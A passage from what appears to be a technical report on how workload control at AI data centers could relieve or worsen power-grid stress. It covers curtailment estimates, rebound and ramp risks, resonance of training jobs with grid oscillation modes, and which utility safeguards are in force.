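|---|---|
| 100% | 21.9 |
| 50% | 43.8 |
| 25% | 87.6 |
| 10% | 219 |

At the Phoenix level of 25 percent for three hours, a site would use up its 87.6 hours in about 29 events a year.

Colangelo and colleagues cite a related estimate that cutting power use by about 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW. Those cuts equal up to about 50 hours of full-power use a year, a curtailment rate of 0.57 percent. Emerald AI now claims that its approach could make room for more than 100 GW.

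The conversion does not show how much a site can cut in the worst hour, which may differ greatly between two sites with the same annual rate. In the example above, when other demand reaches 100 GW, the new data centers have to shut down completely or run on their own power. If they can cut only 25 percent, they still draw 7.5 GW that the region was not built to supply. Likewise, 100 GW of data centers that could cut only a quarter of their demand would still need 75 GW at the peak, which would have to come from reserves or new plants. Workload control at the levels tested so far therefore cannot deliver the Duke headroom without batteries or generators.

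The estimate assumes that power can flow freely within each region, but limits on local lines can cause shortfalls. *Evaluating Grid Resilience in the Era of Ever-Increasing Data Centers* (Du, Ardiles-Cruze and Mohammadi, 2026) simulates 45 minutes of disruption on a small standard test grid after a data center doubles in size from about 26 to 53 MW. When generation is lost, the grid fails to supply 9 megawatt-hours, none of it at the data center. When nearby lines lose most of their capacity, the shortfall is 23 megawatt-hours, 20 of them at the data center. The simulation exaggerates the disruption by cutting six lines to 5 percent of their normal limits, but the result is consistent with PJM's experience in the July 2026 heat wave.

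Some curtailment events last much longer than the 1.7-hour average. PJM's paid reductions on July 2, 2026 lasted eight hours, and winter storms can last for days. The London cluster held a 10 percent reduction for ten hours, but a site that delays half of its work for three days builds up a large backlog.

A company that agreed to give up 22 full-power hours a year to connect a year earlier would gain about 8,700 hours of computing in the first year. Companies may still refuse if the contract does not limit the number of calls to reduce power, or if their own customers have paid for guaranteed service. Colangelo and colleagues expect that cloud companies will have to offer lower prices or more computing to customers who accept delays.

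Song and colleagues note that grid operators generally calculate spare capacity by assuming that a new customer will draw its maximum demand at the annual peak, without allowing for flexibility. Under such planning rules, a data center willing to cut its demand may still have to wait for new lines.

Norris has since joined Google, which has an interest in faster connections. The Duke method is simple enough for others to check, and its main point, that the grid has unused capacity in most hours, is sound. Its estimate is best treated as an upper limit to test against local conditions. One way to account for those conditions is to choose sites differently. Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that combines flexible power use with better siting, instead of letting developers pick a location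 and then wait years to learn whether the grid can serve it.

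## How automated workload control could worsen grid stress

Workload control software cut the demand of small AI clusters on request in Phoenix and London. Such software could also restore demand too quickly, move it to a part of the grid without the capacity to supply it, or make many sites change their demand at once. Cryptocurrency mines in Texas have already caused some of these problems. For AI data centers, nearly all the evidence of these problems comes from simulations.

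### Sites that return together

When an operator ends a curtailment, it tells every site at about the same time. If each site immediately resumes its paused jobs, demand jumps. The jump can exceed the original cut if sites have idle computers to catch up on delayed work. The Phoenix trial avoided this by restoring demand gradually.

An illustrative example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose twenty 200 MW sites each cut their demand by 25 percent:

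20 × 200 × 0.25 = 1,000 MW

ERCOT's software sends power plants new instructions every five minutes. Between instructions, ERCOT relies on regulation, a reserve that automatically offsets small imbalances. *ERCOT Experience With Flexibility in Large Loads* (Springer, 2023) reports that ERCOT bought an average of about 325 MW of regulation for lowering output in 2023. The table assumes ERCOT has the same amount for raising output, which it would need when demand returns.

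| | All sites return within one minute | All start together, each limited to 20 MW per minute | One site returns each minute for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ramp rate | 1,000 MW per minute | 400 MW per minute | 50 MW per minute |
| Demand returning in five minutes | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW |
| Share of the regulation reserve | 308% | 308% | 77% |

The middle column applies a limit that Southern Company, which owns utilities in the Southeast, sets for each large site. The limit slows each site's return, but all 1,000 MW still comes back before the power plants get new instructions. Only the staged return stays within the reserve.

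The one-minute return would lower frequency by about 0.11 Hz, based on Springer's figure of 895 MW per 0.1 Hz for Texas. ERCOT's *Changes in Load influencing System Frequency* (2022) found that an extra 100 MW of demand lowered frequency by an average of 0.013 Hz, which implies a drop of 0.13 Hz. Either drop would put frequency slightly below 59.91 Hz. At the time of that study, ERCOT could declare an emergency if frequency stayed below that level for 15 minutes. Other reserves would normally correct the drop sooner, but the operator may have few left in a shortage.

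Nobody appears to have documented a harmful rebound from AI workload control. *Dynamic Resilience Assessment of Power Systems With Data Center Load Events* (2026) compared 1,000 ways of bringing data centers back after a disturbance, using simulations of a grid on which they made up 40 percent of the load. Smaller steps and longer pauses generally disturbed the grid less but slowed recovery.

A grid recovering from a blackout is more fragile because few generators are running. *Data Center-Aware Load Pickup in Power System Restoration* (2026) simulated such a grid as data centers and other customers reconnected. Even if the operator times the other customers' reconnection to protect frequency, the grid can still breach its limits if a data center's batteries reach their maximum power or run out of stored energy. The paper therefore proposes reserving battery capacity for both charging and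 discharging, so that a site can absorb unexpected changes in its own demand.

### Many sites following one signal

Large customers in Texas can respond to wholesale prices without telling ERCOT. In a scenario Springer described, a power plant fails and the price jumps at the next five-minute calculation. Hundreds or thousands of megawatts of mining load then switch off within minutes. ERCOT's software has not allowed for this drop when instructing power plants, so generation exceeds demand and frequency rises. The price then falls, the mines restart, and the price may jump again.

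Springer presented this loop as a risk and did not report an actual case. But ERCOT had observed its main component, fast changes in demand that the dispatch software had not predicted. Springer (2023), in *Integrating Large, Flexible Loads*, counted 155 five-minute intervals in 2023 in which the change in large loads' demand exceeded all the regulation ERCOT had bought. In another 556 intervals, it exceeded half that amount. The chart behind these counts covers January to August, so the 155 intervals were about 0.2 percent of the total.

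On eight days that summer, at least 300 MW of large load ramped up within 15 minutes while prices were above $250 per megawatt-hour and reserves were falling.

Transmission charges can also act as a common signal. Under a rule called four coincident peak, or 4CP, a large customer's transmission charge for the next year depends on its demand during the summer's monthly peaks, so customers try to predict those peaks and switch off. ERCOT's data on 18 large flexible loads suggest that many of them responded mainly to 4CP. Weighted by size, the loads cut their demand in 79 percent of high-price intervals in the 4CP months, but in 48 percent of those in the rest of the year.

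This signal does not match the grid's needs very well. Collins (2026), in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, told ERCOT's board that 4CP produces large reductions in peak summer hours but not when the system is most stressed. That stress is greatest when net load (demand minus wind and solar output) peaks, often in the evening or outside summer. TheEnergyMag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) discusses a possible change to 12 monthly peaks, which would spread the incentive over the year but still encourage all large customers to cut demand at the same times.

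Bitcoin mines also have a reason to ignore high electricity prices when mining pays well. Majumder (2026), in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, studied hourly data from three Texas zones in 2021 and 2022. Hashprice is the revenue a miner can expect from a given amount of computing. At the median hashprice, a 10 percent rise in the electricity price lowered mining demand by about 3 percent, once the price was high enough for mines to respond at all. The reduction was about 5 percent at the 25th percentile of hashprice and close to zero at the 75th. All miners face much the same hashprice, so a high hashprice could weaken the response of every mine in the state.

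AI computing has begun to use the same signals. Hashrate Index's *An AI GPU Just Responded to an ERCOT 4CP Signal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a GPU running inference cut its power to about a quarter of its normal level in under half a second, without a human operator. This was a single GPU, but a fleet that responded as fast would give the grid no time to adjust.

*The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou, 2026) simulated 11 Texas data centers at their projected 2030 size, divided among six companies that scheduled work to minimize electricity costs. The companies saved between 7 and 29 percent, depending on the company and season. But the sites' combined peak demand rose from 7.18 GW to 9.23 GW in summer and 9.33 GW in winter, because work piled up in the cheapest hours. The largest change in one site's demand within an hour rose from 190 to 1,600 MW.

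These estimates are upper bounds because the main simulations put no cost or limit on interrupting jobs or changing power use quickly. The job data came from a cloud service that sells spare GPU time, where work is unusually easy to delay. A company that earns far more from its computing than it pays for electricity would have little reason to adjust its workload this aggressively in response to prices, and would also offer the grid less flexibility.

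Springer's preferred safeguard is to include flexible loads in the dispatch calculation. A customer registered as a controllable load resource states the price at which it will cut demand, and ERCOT's software schedules the customer and power plants together. Few customers have chosen this. A report by Charles River Associates, which Collins presented, lists six such resources qualified for ERCOT's main fast reserve in 2025, totaling 252 MW. Another 7,568 MW of load qualified without joining the dispatch.

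ERCOT's *Registration, Interconnection, and Operation of Customers with Large Loads* (2023) also proposed to limit the ramp rates of large loads that stayed outside the dispatch. Miners objected that slow ramps would force them to keep buying power at prices they did not want to pay. The proposal is now marked as withdrawn.

### Work moved into another stressed area

A company with data centers in several areas can respond to a power shortage in one by moving work to another. This lowers demand in the first area but raises it in the second, whose grid operator may have had no warning. If a heat wave covers both areas, the second may have little power to spare.

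The trial that moved queries from Virginia to Chicago was too small to test this. Pan and colleagues studied the effect on power lines within Texas. They counted congested line-hours (one line close to its limit for one hour) and compared the totals with those under a schedule that ignored prices.

| What the companies could do | Saving on electricity | Change in congested line-hours, summer |
|---|---|---|
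| Mainly delay work | 10.4% | −33.5% |
| Move work between sites | 13.3% | −15.5% |
| Both | 17.6% | +0.1% |

Delaying work or moving it between sites relieved the network when each was used on its own, but allowing both removed the benefit. Companies could then concentrate their work at the cheapest sites in the cheapest hours, which relieved 1,689 line-hours of congestion but created 1,699 elsewhere. Limiting how fast each site could change its demand did not solve the problem, because lines still overload when too much work moves to one site, even slowly.

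The model covers one week per season and leaves out voltage, sudden equipment failures and grid stability. Its results are reasonable evidence that price-driven shifting can move congestion around, but the near-perfect cancellation may be specific to this network.

Flexible data centers may also lead to fewer batteries on the grid over time by making them less profitable. Battery owners earn money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. In a separate simulation of the whole continent, flexible data centers bought so much cheap power that the weekly value of this trade fell by a third at one Texas location. The time a battery needed to pay for itself rose from about 12 to 17 years, longer than its assumed life of 15. Batteries supply some of the reserves that Texas needs when demand changes suddenly, so having fewer of them would worsen the other problems described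 in this section.

Grid operators could manage these shifts better if they could predict them. Pan and colleagues replaced individual jobs with a simpler model of each site's energy needs and power limits. The model reproduced total costs well, but its hourly demand for one site was off by an average of 360 MW. Better predictions would require companies to share more information about their workloads, which they may consider confidential.

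No rule appears to require a company to notify a grid operator before moving computing work onto that operator's grid. Requiring this notice and limiting how much extra demand each site may accept in an emergency would be direct safeguards.

### Separating growth from timing

Moving work into an area does more harm during a disruption than on an ordinary day. The July 2026 study by Du and colleagues measured this effect separately from that of growth. On a small test grid, it combined the 45-minute losses of generation and line capacity and changed only the load at one exposed location.

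| Load at the exposed location | Energy the grid failed to supply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary customers averaging 26 MW, with a peak of 31 MW | 6.2 MWh |
| Data center at a constant 26 MW | 3.2 MWh |
| Data center at a constant 53 MW | 22.9 MWh |
| Data center averaging 53 MW, but 20 percent higher during the disruption | 30.8 MWh |

Replacing ordinary customers with a data center that used the same total energy nearly halved the shortfall, because the data center's demand did not peak during the disruption. Doubling the data center added 19.7 megawatt-hours to the shortfall. Shifting its demand toward the disruption, without changing its total energy use, added another 7.9 megawatt-hours, or 34.4 percent.

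The extra demand during the disruption was also 7.9 megawatt-hours, so the grid supplied none of it. Nearly all the added shortfall fell on the data center's own location. In this model, a company that moved work into such an area would mostly have hurt itself. On a real grid, the result would depend on which customers the utility disconnected.

### Job schedules that match a grid's natural frequency

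An automated scheduler usually chooses a training job's settings for speed. Those settings could accidentally produce an iteration time that matches the period of one of the grid's oscillation modes, and the grid would then amplify the job's power swings.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, from June 2026, proposes a check before the job starts. It calculates the largest number of GPUs that could run in step without moving the grid's frequency by more than a chosen amount. In the worst case, when the job's frequency exactly matches the mode, the limit is

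N = 8π × E × Δf × ζ × f / (60 × B² × a)

E is the energy stored in the two groups of generators that swing against each other. Δf is the largest acceptable frequency change, ζ is the mode's damping ratio, and f is its natural frequency. B measures how strongly the data center's side takes part in the swing, and a is the amplitude, in watts, that each GPU contributes at the job's basic frequency.

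For a standard test grid based on New England, E is 18.06 billion watt-seconds, f is 0.6 Hz, B is 0.639 and a is 249 watts. With Δf at 0.05 Hz and a damping ratio of 3 percent, the limit N is about 67,000 GPUs. The limit rises in proportion to the damping ratio, to 111,500 GPUs at 5 percent and 222,900 at 10 percent.

In the low-damping case, a job with 100,000 GPUs and iterations of 1.67 seconds would move the frequency by 0.075 Hz, crossing the 0.05 Hz threshold after about ten seconds. With iterations of 2.5 seconds, the same job would move it by only 0.010 Hz. The operator can lengthen the iterations by adjusting how much data the job processes in each one, though this may slow training. The job would have to avoid iterations of 1.61 to 1.72 seconds, and also those of 3.27 to 3.40 seconds, whose second harmonic excites the mode.

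The criterion has not yet been tested against measurements from a real data center. It covers one mode at a fixed operating point, but the frequency and damping of real modes change as power plants start and stop. It also assumes an ideal square wave, which makes it conservative. The paper argues that screening should be routine on the Eastern Interconnection, whose slower modes would make the limit about three times tighter. But that comparison uses the stored energy of the test grid, which serves only 6,100 MW. PJM alone was serving nearly 100,000 MW on the morning of the July 2026 transfer. The limit rises in proportion to stored energy, so it would take a much larger job to cause the same frequency swing on the Eastern Interconnection.

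Demand response could also push a job into a dangerous range by accident. If a power cap slows a job with 1.5-second iterations by 10 percent, each iteration takes

1.5 / 0.9 ≈ 1.67 seconds

which is the worst value in the example above. The cap would also shrink the power swing, so the result might still be harmless, but a scheduler should check the new iteration time as well as the old one.

*Data Center Oscillation Isolation and Grid Support* examines a battery that smooths a site's power by reacting only to the power the site draws from the grid. Such a battery cannot distinguish swings that began in the servers from those that began on the grid. If it reduces the servers' swings at a given frequency to a tenth of their original size, it also suppresses at least 90 percent of the site's natural response to grid disturbances at that frequency. Measuring voltage and frequency as well can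 resolve this conflict, but suppressing swings in one frequency range can still amplify them in another. In one example, the controller cut swings at 3 Hz to 11 percent of their original size but more than doubled those near 48 Hz.

### When a promised reduction does not come

Suppose a grid operator counts on 1,000 MW of workload reductions, so it does not start another power plant. If the link to some sites fails, their controllers crash, or the data on their flexible jobs are out of date, part of the reduction does not happen. The operator discovers this only after the shortage has begun, too late for a slow-starting plant to help.

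Springer points out that if an operator cautiously assumes loads won't fall and they do, it will have started more plants than it needed, and customers will pay for the extra ones.

No public report appears to describe a communications failure that stopped a data center from curtailing. In Texas, however, large loads have failed to curtail for economic reasons. On 27 days in 2023, at least 350 MW of large load stayed on even though prices exceeded $500 per megawatt-hour. Majumder's findings suggest that some miners may have kept running because they were still making money.

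A reduction can also come too early. ERCOT pays some customers to be ready to cut demand in an emergency. According to the Charles River Associates report, ERCOT has found that participants, mainly cryptocurrency miners, switch off on their own when prices rise. They are already off when the emergency call comes, so the call produces no further reduction. These customers can also afford to bid low for the contracts, which lowers the payment to others who would actually cut demand when called.

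An instruction from the grid operator may pass through several parties before it reaches the computers. ERCOT (2026) describes an early-curtailment program, not yet fully in operation, in which electronic instructions go through a company that represents the customer in the market. The site then has 30 minutes to reduce its demand. With workload control, the site's own software must also pass the instruction on to individual jobs. A test that checks only whether the site received the instruction would miss a failure to pass it on to those jobs.

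A site also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. Returning to full power would be the worst choice in a shortage, because a telecommunications failure could bring every curtailed site back at once. Shutting down would also be dangerous, because the same failure could remove thousands of megawatts of demand, as a voltage dip did in Northern Virginia. A safer rule would be to hold the current level for a set time, then change it slowly after a random delay.

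### Deliberate synchronization

Someone who rents computing capacity could also create an oscillation on purpose. Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this in a laboratory in November 2026 (*Rented Oscillations*, 2026). They connected a small group of real computers to a simulation of the Saudi grid and scaled the group up to represent a 1,000 MW data center.

One defense monitors the site's total power, identifies the jobs causing a swing and changes their timing so that the swings largely cancel out. It reduced the facility's power swings from 199 to 31 MW and frequency swings at a generator in Riyadh from 0.067 to 0.020 Hz. The jobs run somewhat more slowly as a result.

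The defense works without knowing anyone's intentions, which is useful because ordinary jobs can by chance produce the same kind of oscillation as an attack when a few large ones account for much of a site's demand. No such attack on a real grid appears to have been publicly reported, and no rule yet requires this kind of monitoring.

### Which safeguards are in force

Some utilities already require parts of what automated control would need, although they wrote most of these rules for ordinary operation and recovery after faults. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2026) compares the requirements of seven utilities and grid operators as of 2025.

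| Safeguard | Required somewhere | Only proposed or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Staged return | American Electric Power and Dominion require a plan from each large customer | Random delays, and one schedule for many sites |
| Ramp limits | Southern Company allows at most 20 MW per minute in normal operation | ERCOT's 2023 proposal, now withdrawn |
| Consent to reconnection | Pacific Gas & Electric's control center must give permission | A general rule for the end of a curtailment |
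| Safe defaults | Pacific Gas & Electric restricts unattended remote restarts | A rule for sites that lose contact while curtailed |
| Live telemetry | ERCOT requires readings at least every 10 seconds, over duplicate links | Live data on how much computing a site can still pause |
| Joint testing | Southern Company checks a site's curtailment and ramp rates before it enters full service | Tests of many sites at once |
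| Screening of training schedules | None found | The June 2026 criterion |

Nearly all the requirements in force apply to one site at a time. As the illustrative example shows, twenty sites that each obey a ramp limit can still overwhelm the reserve if they start together. Plans for staged return have the same weakness unless someone coordinates them across sites.

If sites need a dispatcher's consent to reconnect, the dispatcher can bring them back one after another. This works well for a few large sites. With hundreds of sites, or during an emergency that occupies the control room, the dispatcher would need software to issue the permissions, and that software could fail too.

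Random delays need no communication, so they could serve as a backup. But if the twenty sites in the example each returned at a random moment within 20 minutes, there would be about a 21 percent chance of seven or more returning in any given five-minute interval. That would add at least 350 MW, slightly more than the regulation reserve. Assigned time slots are therefore better when communications work, and a random backup would be safer with a longer window.

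Telemetry shows the operator how much power a site is drawing now but not how much it could cut. Joint tests are the best evidence of that, particularly if they are unannounced, measure the whole site and include a deliberately broken communications link. They take up some of the data center's computing time, which may explain why utilities have not demanded more tests.

The rules also have to distinguish between demand returning after a voltage dip and demand returning after a curtailment. The Texas ride-through rule requires a fast return after a dip, but the same speed after a curtailment could cause the rebound described above. The site's controls therefore have to detect which event reduced its demand.

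### The case for controllable data centers

A grid operator can tell a few data centers to wait ten minutes before restarting and then measure the result. It cannot do this with a city's air conditioners, although ordinary customers are predictable on average. Mughees and colleagues argue that data centers can help the grid absorb wind and solar power, without any loss of computing service, by limiting how quickly their power use changes, delaying flexible work and coordinating their batteries with the grid.

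Two of the simulation results above support this view. Congestion was lower when Texas data centers mainly delayed work, and the shortfall was smaller when a data center with constant demand replaced ordinary customers.

Data centers could also react faster than many power plants. *Fast Frequency Response Potential of Data Centers through Workload Modulation* (2025) simulated sites that reduced their computing and discharged UPS batteries when frequency fell, and found that the grid became more stable. But a backlog of work builds up while a site helps the grid. *Modeling and Stability of Power Systems With Coupled Data Center and Grid* (2026) models a control rule that weighs this backlog against the grid's frequency, which would let designers check the combined system for instability before using it.

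Texas also shows that large customers can provide a reserve on a commercial scale. In 2025 they supplied just over 40 percent of ERCOT's main fast reserve, an average of more than 1,100 MW, according to figures Collins presented. Most of them do this outside the dispatch, and many use a simple relay that disconnects them when frequency falls too far. ERCOT did not have to call on them in an energy emergency that year, so the record shows more about their availability than their performance under stress.
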